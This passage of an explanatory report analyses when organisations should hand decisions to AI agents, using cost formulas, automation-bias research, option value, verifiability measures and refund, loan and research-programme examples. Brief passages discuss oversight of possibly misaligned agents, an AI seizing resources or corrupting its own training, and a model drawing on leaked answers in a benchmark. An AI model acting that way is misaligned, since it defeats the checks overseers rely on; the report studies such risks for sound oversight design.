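Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers should rate automation and human control separately. A single scale from "the person decides" to "the computer decides" wrongly treats every gain in the machine's authority as a loss of human control. A camera that sets its own focus and exposure is highly automated, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. A surgical robot can give a surgeon finer control over an incision. Only some tasks, such as inflating an airbag, call for high automation and little human control at the moment of action, because there is no time to ask anyone.

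Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose automatic system for pushing down the nose contributed to two fatal crashes. The manufacturer had left the system out of the pilots' manual and had not trained them to override it. Too much human control can also be dangerous, so aircraft prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust before the wheels bear weight.

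Others had criticized the single scale before Shneiderman, who quotes a 2013 warning by Bradshaw and colleagues about damaging "myths of autonomy". He disagrees with Johnson and colleagues, who in 2014 described people and machines as partners in joint work. He sees the computer as a tool and thinks that calling it a teammate blurs who is responsible. But both he and Johnson's group deny that a designer's main choice is how much work to take away from the person.

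Two shops could both let an AI agent pay refunds at level 7 of the automation scale. One sets a daily limit, gives the manager a live list of payments and lets her freeze the agent with one click. The other only sends its manager a notice after each payment. Both shops are at the same level, but the first manager has far more control, mostly over the overall flow of refunds rather than each payment.

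This kind of control needs many similar decisions. A manager who sees ten unusual refunds in the morning can change the rules before the afternoon. The directors of the research institute choose a programme once in ten years, so they have no series of decisions to correct and must exercise control when they make the choice. They could do this by changing an AI system's assumptions about cost or scientific promise and seeing how its ranking of programmes changes. If a slight change to one doubtful assumption reverses the ranking, they learn that the ranking depends on that assumption, which a recommendation alone would not have shown them.

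### Does approving a suggestion count as checking it?

At level 5, a clerk who clicks "approve" has the authority but may not have checked anything. The FAA standard describes automation bias as the habit of using automation as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to notice a problem that the automation has missed, and errors of commission, when they accept its decision without cross-checking or despite contrary evidence. A clerk makes an error of omission by overlooking a duplicate claim because no warning appeared, and an error of commission by paying a claim marked "genuine" although the photograph shows a different lamp.

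According to the FAA, early training may reduce errors of commission among new users, but it is less likely to reduce errors of omission or errors by experts. Experience in the work therefore does not guarantee that a person will avoid automation bias.

Reliability can make the problem worse, because people tend to monitor less after a long run without mistakes. Human-factors researchers call this complacency. The National Research Council lists detecting rare, unexpected events among the weaknesses of skilled controllers. The FAA warns that people become less likely to notice an important signal the more often uneventful ones recur, and that they can't stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it.

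Simple arithmetic shows the effect on approvals. If an agent's proposals are wrong at a rate *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, the rate that gets through is

*e* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a new refund agent is wrong in 10% of cases and an alert clerk catches 80% of its mistakes, so 2% of refunds are still wrong. A year later the agent is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the clerk, who now sees few mistakes, catches 20% of them, so 0.8% of refunds are wrong. The numbers are invented, but they show how the final error rate can fall while the human check gets worse. Anyone who watches only the final rate may credit the clerk with an improvement that came from the agent.

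This may be acceptable for refunds, but for a high-stakes decision it undermines the purpose of the human reviewer, which is to catch the rare bad case.

Approval prompts also resemble alarms, which people learn to ignore or turn off when most of them are false, as the FAA notes. When an AI agent prompts before every action, each prompt for an action that was fine is, in effect, a false alarm. CodeBuddy lets users permanently approve a command, which switches off part of the alarm. That may be sensible for harmless commands, but users who are tired of the prompts have the same motive to permanently approve dangerous ones. Counting approvals can also mislead. For example, Anthropic's estimate of how often a human is involved in its agents' actions doesn't measure how many of those actions anyone examined.

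The older findings come from cockpits, control rooms and laboratory tasks, and they may not transfer exactly to AI agents. An approval prompt interrupts its reader, so it could be harder to overlook than a dial on a panel. But a pilot has instruments that are independent of the autopilot, while someone approving an agent's command often sees little beyond the agent's own description of it.

The FAA advises designers to give evidence from other sources the same prominence as the automation's output, so that people can look for contradictions before they act. In the shop, the order record and the photograph would appear beside the recommendation, just as prominently. The FAA also cites laboratory experiments in which short periods of automation, alternating with about ten minutes of manual control, did not harm performance. The shop could have clerks decide a sample of claims before they see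 the agent's recommendation, which would also preserve some of their skill. It could measure *d* directly by occasionally inserting claims it knew to be false.

None of this is easy to copy for the research programme. An air traffic controller can judge a suggestion using the radar picture and knowledge of the airspace. A director who receives a well-argued proposal for ten years of work has few independent signs that it is wrong, and inserting false proposals would tell her little about her ability to spot a subtly bad one. The FAA's ceiling keeps the decision with the director, but it gives less protection as the suggestion becomes harder to check. One precaution is to have the directors write down their own ranking and reasons before they read the AI's. A disagreement would not show which ranking was right, but it would give them something specific to examine.

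## Why would starting with low-stakes, checkable, reversible decisions be right?

Most of the schemes, standards and laws described so far rest on experience and judgement. A short calculation gives a reason for them by comparing what an organisation gains from letting AI settle a decision with what it loses from the AI's mistakes, whether or not people catch them. The calculation also shows when the organisation should hand over decisions in a different order.

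### The value of one delegated decision

The net value of delegating a decision is

*B* − *c* − *p*[*d* · *u* + (1 − *d*) · *L*].

*B* is the gain over having a person decide, before counting the AI's mistakes, and *c* is the cost of checking. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The check catches a mistake in time with probability *d*, and undoing it then costs *u*. Otherwise, the mistake costs *L*. The expression in square brackets is the average cost of one mistake. *L* measures the stakes, *c* and *d* measure verifiability, and *u* measures reversibility. The table applies the formula to the refund and the research programme, with invented figures.

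| | $40 refund | Ten-year research programme |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over a human deciding, *B* | $5 | $50,000 |
| Cost of checking, *c* | $0.10 | $5,000 |
| Chance of error, *p* | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of catching an error in time, *d* | 95% | 20% |
| Cost of undoing an error, *u* | $2 | $100,000 |
| Loss if the error stands, *L* | $40 | $2 million |
| Average cost of a mistake | $3.90 | $1.62 million |
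| **Net value of delegating** | **about +$4.70** | **−$36,000** |

The AI is wrong equally often in both columns, but delegation is worthwhile only for the refund. The shop saves $4.90 per refund after paying for the check. An average mistake costs less than that, so the shop would save money even if the AI were always wrong. The institute avoids a loss only if the AI gets no more than about 2.8% of such choices wrong.

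Reversibility helps only with mistakes that somebody notices, because the formula multiplies *u* by *d*. If the institute halved the cost of undoing a bad programme, it would save only $500 on average. If better checks raised *d* from 20% to 60%, it would save $38,000, and delegation would be barely worthwhile, with a net gain of $2,000. Noticing a mistake doesn't help if nobody can repair it, because *u* then equals *L* and *d* drops out of the formula.

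If two decisions offer the same gain and the AI errs equally often on both, delegating the one with lower stakes, cheaper and better checks, and easier repair is worth at least as much as delegating the other. This is the simplest argument for the graduated order, and it depends on the gains being equal. If the gain from the AI's choice of research programme were $200,000 instead of $50,000, the net value would rise to $114,000, more than the shop gains from 24,000 refunds. An institute that followed the graduated order would still leave that decision until last.

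*B* is easy to get wrong because it should include the mistakes that people would have made, and few institutes know how often their directors choose the wrong programme. Suppose the $50,000 counted only the directors' time. If their mistakes were as frequent and as expensive as the AI's, the true gain would be $131,000 and delegation would be worth +$45,000.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model related to this formula. A worker hands a task to AI, decides how hard to check the result, and redoes the task after catching an error. In the paper's illustrative setting, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%, so handing over the task unchecked would lower the success rate. But the model implies that if the worker catches more than about 38% of the AI's errors, delegating and checking succeeds more often than doing the work by hand.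 An easily checked task can therefore be worth handing to an AI that is worse at it than a person.

The worker in this model doesn't share all of the institution's losses. When a failure occurs, the worker loses 6 units and the institution loses 12, and the institution counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself. Huang and colleagues show that a worker who is poor at spotting errors may then rationally delegate without checking, and that a tiny difference in this ability can switch a worker to a different way of working. A clerk who loses nothing when the shop pays a false claim has little reason to make even a ten-cent check. The organisation may therefore calculate the value of a decision using a *d* that its own staff have no incentive to achieve.

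### Waiting for information

The formula treats delegation as a choice to make now or never. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, asked what changes if one can wait and learn before making a choice such as whether to clear wild land. Clearing it is irreversible, while leaving it alone keeps both options open until people know more about its worth. The gain from keeping both options open is called the quasi-option value, and an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves it out.

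Suppose a research institute can sign a ten-year contract for an AI system to distribute its grants. The system is equally likely to be better than the present committee, which would be worth $30,000 a year, or worse, which would cost $20,000 a year. A trial elsewhere may show which is true within a year. The table gives the expected value of each choice, ignoring interest.

| | The trial settles the question | Nobody learns anything |
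|---|---|---|
| Sign a binding contract now | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Wait a year, then decide on the other nine | $135,000 | $45,000 |
| Sign now, with a free right to cancel after a year | $140,000 | $50,000 |

Signing a binding contract now has a positive expected value, so a conventional analysis would recommend it. But by waiting, the institute gets half a chance of nine good years and avoids the bad ones altogether. The quasi-option value is the $85,000 difference between waiting and the best immediate commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the underlying value of information as

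E[max(0, *X*)] − max(0, E[*X*]),

where E stands for the expected value and *X* is here the value of the remaining nine years. It comes to $90,000, less the $5,000 that the institute expects to lose by delaying. Because the formula averages the better option in each case, it can never be negative.

If the institute can cancel, it should sign at once, since it risks only one bad year. This is the case for delegating reversible decisions early and holding back irreversible ones. But the argument holds only when more information is coming. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty. If a research programme's results take ten years, waiting one year may bring almost no relevant evidence. The argument then gives no reason to delay, even though the choice is completely irreversible.

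Keeping a decision with people also doesn't postpone it. If the institute must choose a ten-year programme this year, it will commit those ten years whoever chooses. Keeping the decision with people does preserve the option to change who makes the next choice, but that matters mainly when handing over authority is hard to reverse, for example because the committee disbands.

The value of the option varies. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The theory also applies most cleanly to all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between the present and the future.

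### What early decisions teach

The institute in the example learned from someone else's trial. An organisation can also learn by delegating decisions itself, and the best ones to learn from are easy to check and inexpensive to correct. If an agent handles 1,000 refunds and gets 50 wrong, the shop can be fairly confident that the true error rate is between about 3.6% and 6.4%, and learning this costs less than the shop saves by delegating the refunds.

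Low stakes alone are not enough for a useful trial, because a record shows only the mistakes that someone caught. The error rate it suggests is *p* × *d*, the true error rate times the chance of catching a mistake. An AI that chose the wrong programme 5% of the time, with a 20% chance of anyone noticing each mistake, would appear to be wrong 1% of the time. An institute that put this 1% into the formula would conclude that delegating was worth +$28,800, when the true value is −$36,000. Even if every mistake were caught, the institute would need about 107 choices without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the break-even level.

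What an organization learns from early decisions may not apply to later ones. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system, run a pilot or wait. In the model, the pilot beats waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than it costs. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, considers the advice to "start small" incomplete unless the small start builds something that a full system can use. For example, using an AI agent to handle refunds may teach a shop a lot about approval limits and audits but nothing about choosing what to study for ten years.

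Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. Using a technology more widely reveals its effects but may commit society irreversibly, while waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after both wide use and the passage of time. In their model, where a firm's interests differ from society's, the regulator caps how fast the firm may expand and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Among the policies they consider, only this one both gives the best guarantee in the worst case and remains worth enforcing later. Reversible decisions ease the trade-off because an organisation can learn by doing without committing itself. The graduated order restricts only the type of decision handed over, so a cap would add a limit on pace.

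*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives a formal argument for starting where harm is lowest. In its model, sectors of an economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some could not switch back. If sectors differ only in how much damage a disaster would do, the best policy is to adopt the technology in those with damage below a threshold, and to raise the threshold as time passes without a disaster and people come to think one less likely. For example, if people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and expect any such disaster to strike at a rate of 0.2 a year, then after ten years without one they should put the chance at about 3%.

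In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, caution helps because people learn about the technology as time passes, no matter how many sectors have adopted it. They assume this mainly for simplicity, but it rules out learning from early users. The model therefore supports the order but not the idea that success with easy decisions justifies handing over harder ones. It also implies, counterintuitively, that a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's power.

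What an organisation learns can also go out of date, since an error rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which concerns pauses in AI development, allows for safety knowledge that loses value as AI advances. If safety research is equally productive throughout and all its lessons carry over, it is best to do the research first. Later research can be better if stronger models make it more productive and its lessons have less time to go out of date, but delay leaves the earlier period unprotected.

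### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a situation as low-stakes if people care little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Under this definition, the AI must not be able to seize resources or corrupt its own training before people can respond.

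An AI system often performs badly on cases unlike those in its training. When the stakes are low, people can let it make these mistakes, record them and retrain it on them, instead of getting everything right beforehand. Each mistake does little harm, so the whole period of adjustment does little harm too. If the refund agent starts approving false claims for a new type of lamp, the shop loses a few hundred dollars and corrects the agent.

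Christiano's formal goal is for the total shortfall, compared with an AI that shares people's aims, to grow no faster than

*ρ* · *k* · √*T*,

where *T* is the number of decisions, *ρ* the most that one decision can cost and *k* the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect. Take *ρ* as $40 and *k* as 100, and ignore the constant factor that such bounds leave out. After 10,000 refunds the bound is $40 per refund, which is no better than getting every one wrong. After a million it is $4, and after 100 million it is 40 cents. An institute that chooses a programme once a decade never makes enough choices for the average to help, and each mistake can cost it millions.

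The mathematics covers only learning problems with a convex loss, where training can't get stuck in a second-best solution. Training a neural network is not such a problem. Christiano expects a similar result anyway, partly because difficulties in training should hamper well-intentioned and badly intentioned models alike. He proposed the setting to isolate the research problem of finding a good objective to train on, not as a plan for deployment.

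The argument also depends on someone being able to score the decisions accurately. Christiano himself warned that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. If the scores are wrong, retraining on them would reinforce the mistakes. Low stakes give people time to correct mistakes, but people also need checks good enough to find them. The danger grows when many small mistakes share a cause.

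One reader observed that the scores must now generalise to new cases, though the trained system no longer has to. The same reader wondered whether assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano said in a separate exchange that the assumption describes the problem people face, so it doesn't cover a method that creates high stakes of its own. Another objection was to the standard of comparison, since the alternative may be a person rather than the best AI that the same training could produce. More recently, one reader judged that the low-stakes problem is largely solved and that the remaining danger lies in abrupt, irreversible actions, which the low-stakes setting excludes by definition. If that is right, the early stages of the graduated order could go well and still provide little evidence about the risks that matter most.

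### Delegating to an agent one only partly trusts

An organisation may also doubt whether an AI shares its goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal treatment of a person, the principal, who is unsure of an agent's beliefs and values. It distinguishes delegating every possible decision from delegating only some.

Delegating everything requires extreme trust. If principal and agent share values, she should do it only if learning that the agent expects something to be worth at least *t* would always lead her to expect at least *t* as well:

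E_principal[*X* | E_agent(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and threshold *t*.

For a person to be right to delegate every decision to an agent whose values may differ from hers, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions once she learned its beliefs and aims. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that this requires near-perfect alignment.

Delegating some decisions requires much less. Suppose a principal faces a bet on whether it will rain, and gives rain a 50% chance. Her forecaster always reports 60% or 40%, but she believes it is far too cautious and that it always rains after a 60% and never after a 40%. She would overrule some of its choices if she knew its forecast, but its judgement on this question is still better than hers, so she should let it decide whether to take the bet, whatever the price.

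For decisions in between, whether to delegate depends on how well each party would do on the problems likely to arise. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, and Alice does best by always opening it, for an average of 2. Bob can rule out one wrong value before he decides, but he values every payoff either 4 too high or 3 too low, at random. If Alice lets him decide, her average falls to about 1.92, so she should decide herself. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can also open two boxes that she can't, neither of which ever loses money. If each box is equally likely to come up, she averages 0.67 by herself and 1.90 through Bob.

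The second result depends on what Herrmann and colleagues call reach, the set of actions available to the agent. More reach can help, but it can also do great harm because it lets the agent make worse choices. A shop that lets its refund agent change prices therefore faces a new delegation problem, and the agent's record on refunds may be a poor guide to how well it will set prices.

The theorem supports delegating one type of decision at a time, as most of the schemes do, but it doesn't establish that the low-stakes, checkable types should come first. Under the framework, the principal should delegate even a grave decision that nobody can check if she expects the agent to do better on average. The framework also assumes that both parties are perfectly consistent reasoners, which AI systems are not. It leaves open how the principal forms her expectations of the agent, and the graduated order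 addresses that question.

### When the criteria disagree

The formula can rank decisions on which the three criteria disagree, because it expresses all of them in money. An organisation that doesn't yet know *p* can calculate the highest error rate at which delegation would still pay:

*p*\* = (*B* − *c*) / [*d* · *u* + (1 − *d*) · *L*].

The more errors a decision can tolerate, the earlier it can go to AI. The figures below are again invented.

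| Decision | Gain after checking | Chance of catching an error | Cost of undoing | Loss if it stands | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund | $4.90 | 95% | $2 | $40 | Over 100% |
| Deleting old customer records, with a backup | $180 | 100% | $500 | $100,000 | 36% |
| Security proof that a proof assistant checks | $19,500 | 99.9% | $1,000 | $100 million | 19% |
| Routine email, which nobody can unsend | $1.95 | 50% | $30 | $30 | 6.5% |
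| Ten-year research programme | $45,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $2 million | 2.8% |
| Deleting old customer records, no backup | $180 | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0.2% |

The security proof ranks above the email, although a mistake in it could cost over three million times as much, because the check catches 99.9% of errors and redoing a proof costs little. If the check caught only 99%, the proof's tolerable error rate would fall from 19% to 1.9%, below that of the research programme, and few organisations can measure a check's catch rate that precisely. Deleting customer records moves from last place to second if the company keeps a backup, which may be quicker to arrange than a better AI.

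Acemoglu and Lensman combine stakes and reversibility in a similar way. When sectors differ in both, the expected loss depends on the damage multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back. A sector with ten times the damage but only a 5% chance of being unable to switch back may therefore come before one with a 90% chance, although ranking by stakes alone would put it after.

A company with $5 million in the bank may reasonably refuse to risk $100 million on a proof, even if the average outcome is good, because it would not survive the loss. This is an argument for a veto when stakes are very high, such as *HAIF*'s rule that a person must review anything with serious legal, financial or safety consequences.

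A veto on irreversible decisions is harder to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. In that sense, the veto would cover even the refund, since the clerk can't recover the minutes spent reclaiming a mistaken payment. Weighing how hard a decision is to reverse avoids this problem, but someone still has to estimate the difficulty.

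A veto on delegating decisions that could lose more than $1 million would cost an institute the $114,000 that the AI's choice was worth in the more favourable version of the research example. The veto would still be sensible if the institute suspected that the AI's error rate was nearer 12% than 5%, since almost all of the gain disappears at 12%.

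## How can one measure how checkable a decision is?

As the example of the security proof showed, a small error in a check's catch rate can move a decision from near the front of the queue to near the back. "Easy to check" is therefore too loose a description, and it helps to measure five things separately:

- Cost per check is the money and skilled time that one check uses.
- Feedback delay is the time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right.
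- Ground truth is an independent fact against which someone can score the decision, if one exists.
- Noise is how often the check passes a bad decision or rejects a good one.
- Bulk is how many decisions the same check can cover at once.

### Verifier's law

AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives a similar list. It starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and seconds to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Sometimes checking is harder, as with diet advice. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

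Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions for verifiability: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. These conditions let a neural network take many training steps with a clear signal at each one, which is when it learns most.

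His evidence is that most popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But as he notes, a benchmark that didn't meet the conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample leaves out most of the tasks that could prove the law wrong.

The law is about how easily AI can learn a task, not how safely someone can delegate it. Its five conditions leave out stakes and reversibility because a mistake on a practice problem does no harm. Some of the conditions also matter less after training. For example, a shop can delegate refunds even if each check takes an afternoon and gives only a yes or a no.

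Delegated work can also be harder to check than training work because, as Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability*, a check used in training may rely on information that nobody has later. During training on competition mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. A new problem from a user has no stored answer, and checking the result from scratch may be almost as hard as solving the problem. A model can therefore become good at a task through easy checks and still produce work that its users can't check.

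A check may also be good enough for training but miss the mistakes that matter most in use. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working, but a layperson who sees the photographs load can't tell whether strangers can read private messages.

### What a check costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a formula for the cost of having a person check a task:

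cost = *w*(*S*) × *t* / *S*,

where *t* is the feedback delay, *S* is the checker's experience and *w*(*S*) is the wage that someone with that much experience commands. Each task also has a verification budget, the most that its value justifies spending on a check. If a task is cheap to automate but costs more than its budget to check, it falls into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have an incentive to use AI without checking it.

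More experienced people check faster but charge more. At the same wage, someone with twice the experience halves the cost of a check, but if her wage is three times as high, the check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the formula from data, and experience has no natural unit, so the formula can show whether costs rise or fall but not what a particular check would cost.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, measured how much time and money it takes to check realistic work. The researchers collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Other professionals then compared human and AI results without being told which was which. On 220 of these tasks, doing the work took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361 on average, while reviewing a result took 109 minutes and cost $86.

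Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. Her expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time she would need without AI, and *w* now stands for the share of results that are good enough. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, and graders preferred its result to the human one 39% of the time. Once the calculation includes review and rework, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as doing without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the comparisons, it was slower.

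Ignoring the few minutes that the model works, the expert saves time only if more than 27% of results are good enough (109/404). Even if all of them were, she would work only 3.7 times as fast, because each review would still take 109 minutes. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, which raises *w* but doesn't by itself shorten the review.

The review time is probably somewhat too high, because Patwardhan and colleagues measured it with graders who compared two or more results at a time. But their calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When other experts rated the GPT-5 results that had lost these comparisons, they classed about 3% as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis.

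The cost of checking a decision may rise faster than the thoroughness of the check. One of the cost curves that Huang and colleagues suggest is *s* + *s*²/2, where *s* runs from 0 for no checking to 1 for the most thorough check. A check at *s* = 0.5 then costs 0.625, and the most thorough check costs 1.5, or 2.4 times as much.

Making many similar decisions, by contrast, lowers the cost of checking each one. As Wei notes, people can make later checks cheap by preparing an answer key or tests beforehand. If a software team spends $2,000 writing tests that cost a cent to run, checking a thousand code changes costs $2.01 each, compared with just over $2,000 if the tests were used only once.

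### Feedback delay and expert judgement

A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Catalini and colleagues treat this delay as a cost because someone remains liable for a mistake that nobody has yet found. Mistakes also accumulate during the delay. A shop that pays 100 refunds a day and discovers a new kind of fraud after 30 days will have paid 3,000 refunds under the old rules.

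An experienced person can shorten the wait by foreseeing how a decision will turn out, which is why experience lowers the cost in the formula. Kahneman and Klein (2009), two psychologists who had expected to disagree about when people develop this ability, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the situation must contain reliable cues and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions, and some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it. Experts who made long-range political forecasts, however, did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

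The two variables in the formula are therefore linked. When feedback takes years, people get little practice at learning from it, so experience does least to shorten the longest waits. Careful analysis can partly replace intuition, but it takes more of the expert's time.

Feedback can also mislead. Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is prompt and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where people are likely to learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He felt these patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and confirmed his own predictions. A fraud filter could similarly confirm its own predictions if it froze suspicious accounts and counted every customer who then left as a fraudster.

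Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly, so an organisation should rate reviewers separately on each type of decision rather than by profession. Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to their skill, because people feel just as sure of intuitions that aren't based on skill.

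### Decisions whose outcomes nobody sees

Judges, admissions officers and personnel selectors also seldom learn how the people they turned away would have done. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which cases receive a label such as "repaid" or "defaulted".

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into the problem while advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. The records showed what happened when the AI was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it was more generous. The invented figures below illustrate this for 1,000 applications.

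| Officer's decision | AI's recommendation | Applications | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 550 | 40 |
| Approve | Refuse | 50 | 20 |
| Refuse | Approve | 150 | Unknown |
| Refuse | Refuse | 250 | Unknown |

The officer approved 600 loans, and 60 borrowers, or 10%, defaulted. The AI would have approved 700, including 150 that the officer refused. Its default rate would have been 5.7% if all 150 of those borrowers had repaid and 27.1% if none had. It would have matched the officer's rate if 20% of them had defaulted, but the bank can't tell from its records whether the true figure would have been higher or lower. The bank also can't assume that refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same income and credit history, since the officer may have noticed something in an interview that she didn't write down.

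*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a way round this called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose a more lenient officer handled another 1,000 similar applications and approved 800, of which 120 ended in default. The AI ranks those 800 by risk, and the bank drops the riskiest 200. If 42 of the remaining 600 borrowers defaulted, the AI did better than the first officer, who had 60 defaults among the same number of approvals. The bank knows the outcome of every loan in this comparison, so it doesn't have to guess about refused applicants. However, the comparison is fair only if the two officers received similar applications, and the method can't assess an AI that would approve more applicants than the lenient officer did.

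*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) applies similar reasoning to bail, where courts learn whether defendants commit crimes before trial only if judges release them. Because chance largely determined which judge heard a case, the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges could indicate how some of those jailed by strict judges might have behaved. But a judge may care about something other than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so a lower crime rate doesn't prove that the algorithm's decisions were better overall.

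Newer work measures how much remains unknown. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares an AI system with human decision-makers. With one group of human decision-makers and no further information about the cases, the comparison leaves a range of possible results whose width is

(1 + *ℓ*) × P(human refuses, AI approves),

where *ℓ* is the harm of refusing a good borrower relative to the harm of a default. In the loan example, the probability is 0.15. If refusing good borrowers counts for nothing, the width is 0.15, or 150 defaults in 1,000 applications, and if it counts half as much as a default, the width is 0.225. A randomised trial in which only some officers see the AI's advice can narrow the range, because it adds cases with known outcomes. It also reveals exactly how much the advice changes the officers' performance, although the performance of the AI alone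 remains uncertain.

Missing outcomes can also bias the decision-makers. *Who decides?*, a Minneapolis Fed article on algorithms and bail, notes that they may become too harsh if only their lenient mistakes are discovered.

Refund decisions have a mild form of the problem. A shop can inspect a lamp that a customer returns, but if it refuses an honest claim, the customer may shop elsewhere and the shop may never find out. If the shop refuses 200 claims a month, it could pay ten of them at random, ask for the lamps back and see how many were damaged, at a cost of at most $400. Bail decisions are similar in form but harder to check, because a court can't ethically release a random sample of the defendants it considers dangerous.

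### When the check is wrong

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how misleading software tests can be, even though a program either passes or fails them. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, which a model solves by changing the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. It was already a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark, and three engineers had independently reviewed each candidate problem.

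OpenAI re-examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The review found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so working solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

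The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed, not the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark had flaws even if the other 362 problems had none. The audit was also better suited to finding tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code, since tests that accept bad code would mostly belong to problems that models appear to solve.

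People learn little from even a faultless test if the model has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning drew on release notes that described the change. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

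People are also inconsistent checkers. In the GDPval study, experts who judged the same pair of results agreed 71% of the time. If each comparison had one right answer, and experts were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, one expert would be right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. But three reviews cost $258, compared with $361 to do the task from scratch. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which implies about 75% accuracy on the same assumptions. It was faster and cheaper, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders. Many of the comparisons involved style and layout, so some of the disagreement may reflect taste rather than mistakes.

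A check that wrongly rejects good decisions adds a cost that its price doesn't show. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, the check rejects a share *f* of good decisions, and each false alarm costs *h*, the true cost per decision is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h*.

Suppose an automatic refund check costs ten cents to run, the agent is wrong 5% of the time, and the check rejects 10% of the agent's correct decisions. Sending each of those decisions to a clerk loses the $5 that delegation would have saved. Including those losses, the check costs about 58 cents per refund, nearly six times what it costs to run.

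### Scoring the three decisions

An organisation could combine the five measures in a simple score. The cut-offs below are illustrative.

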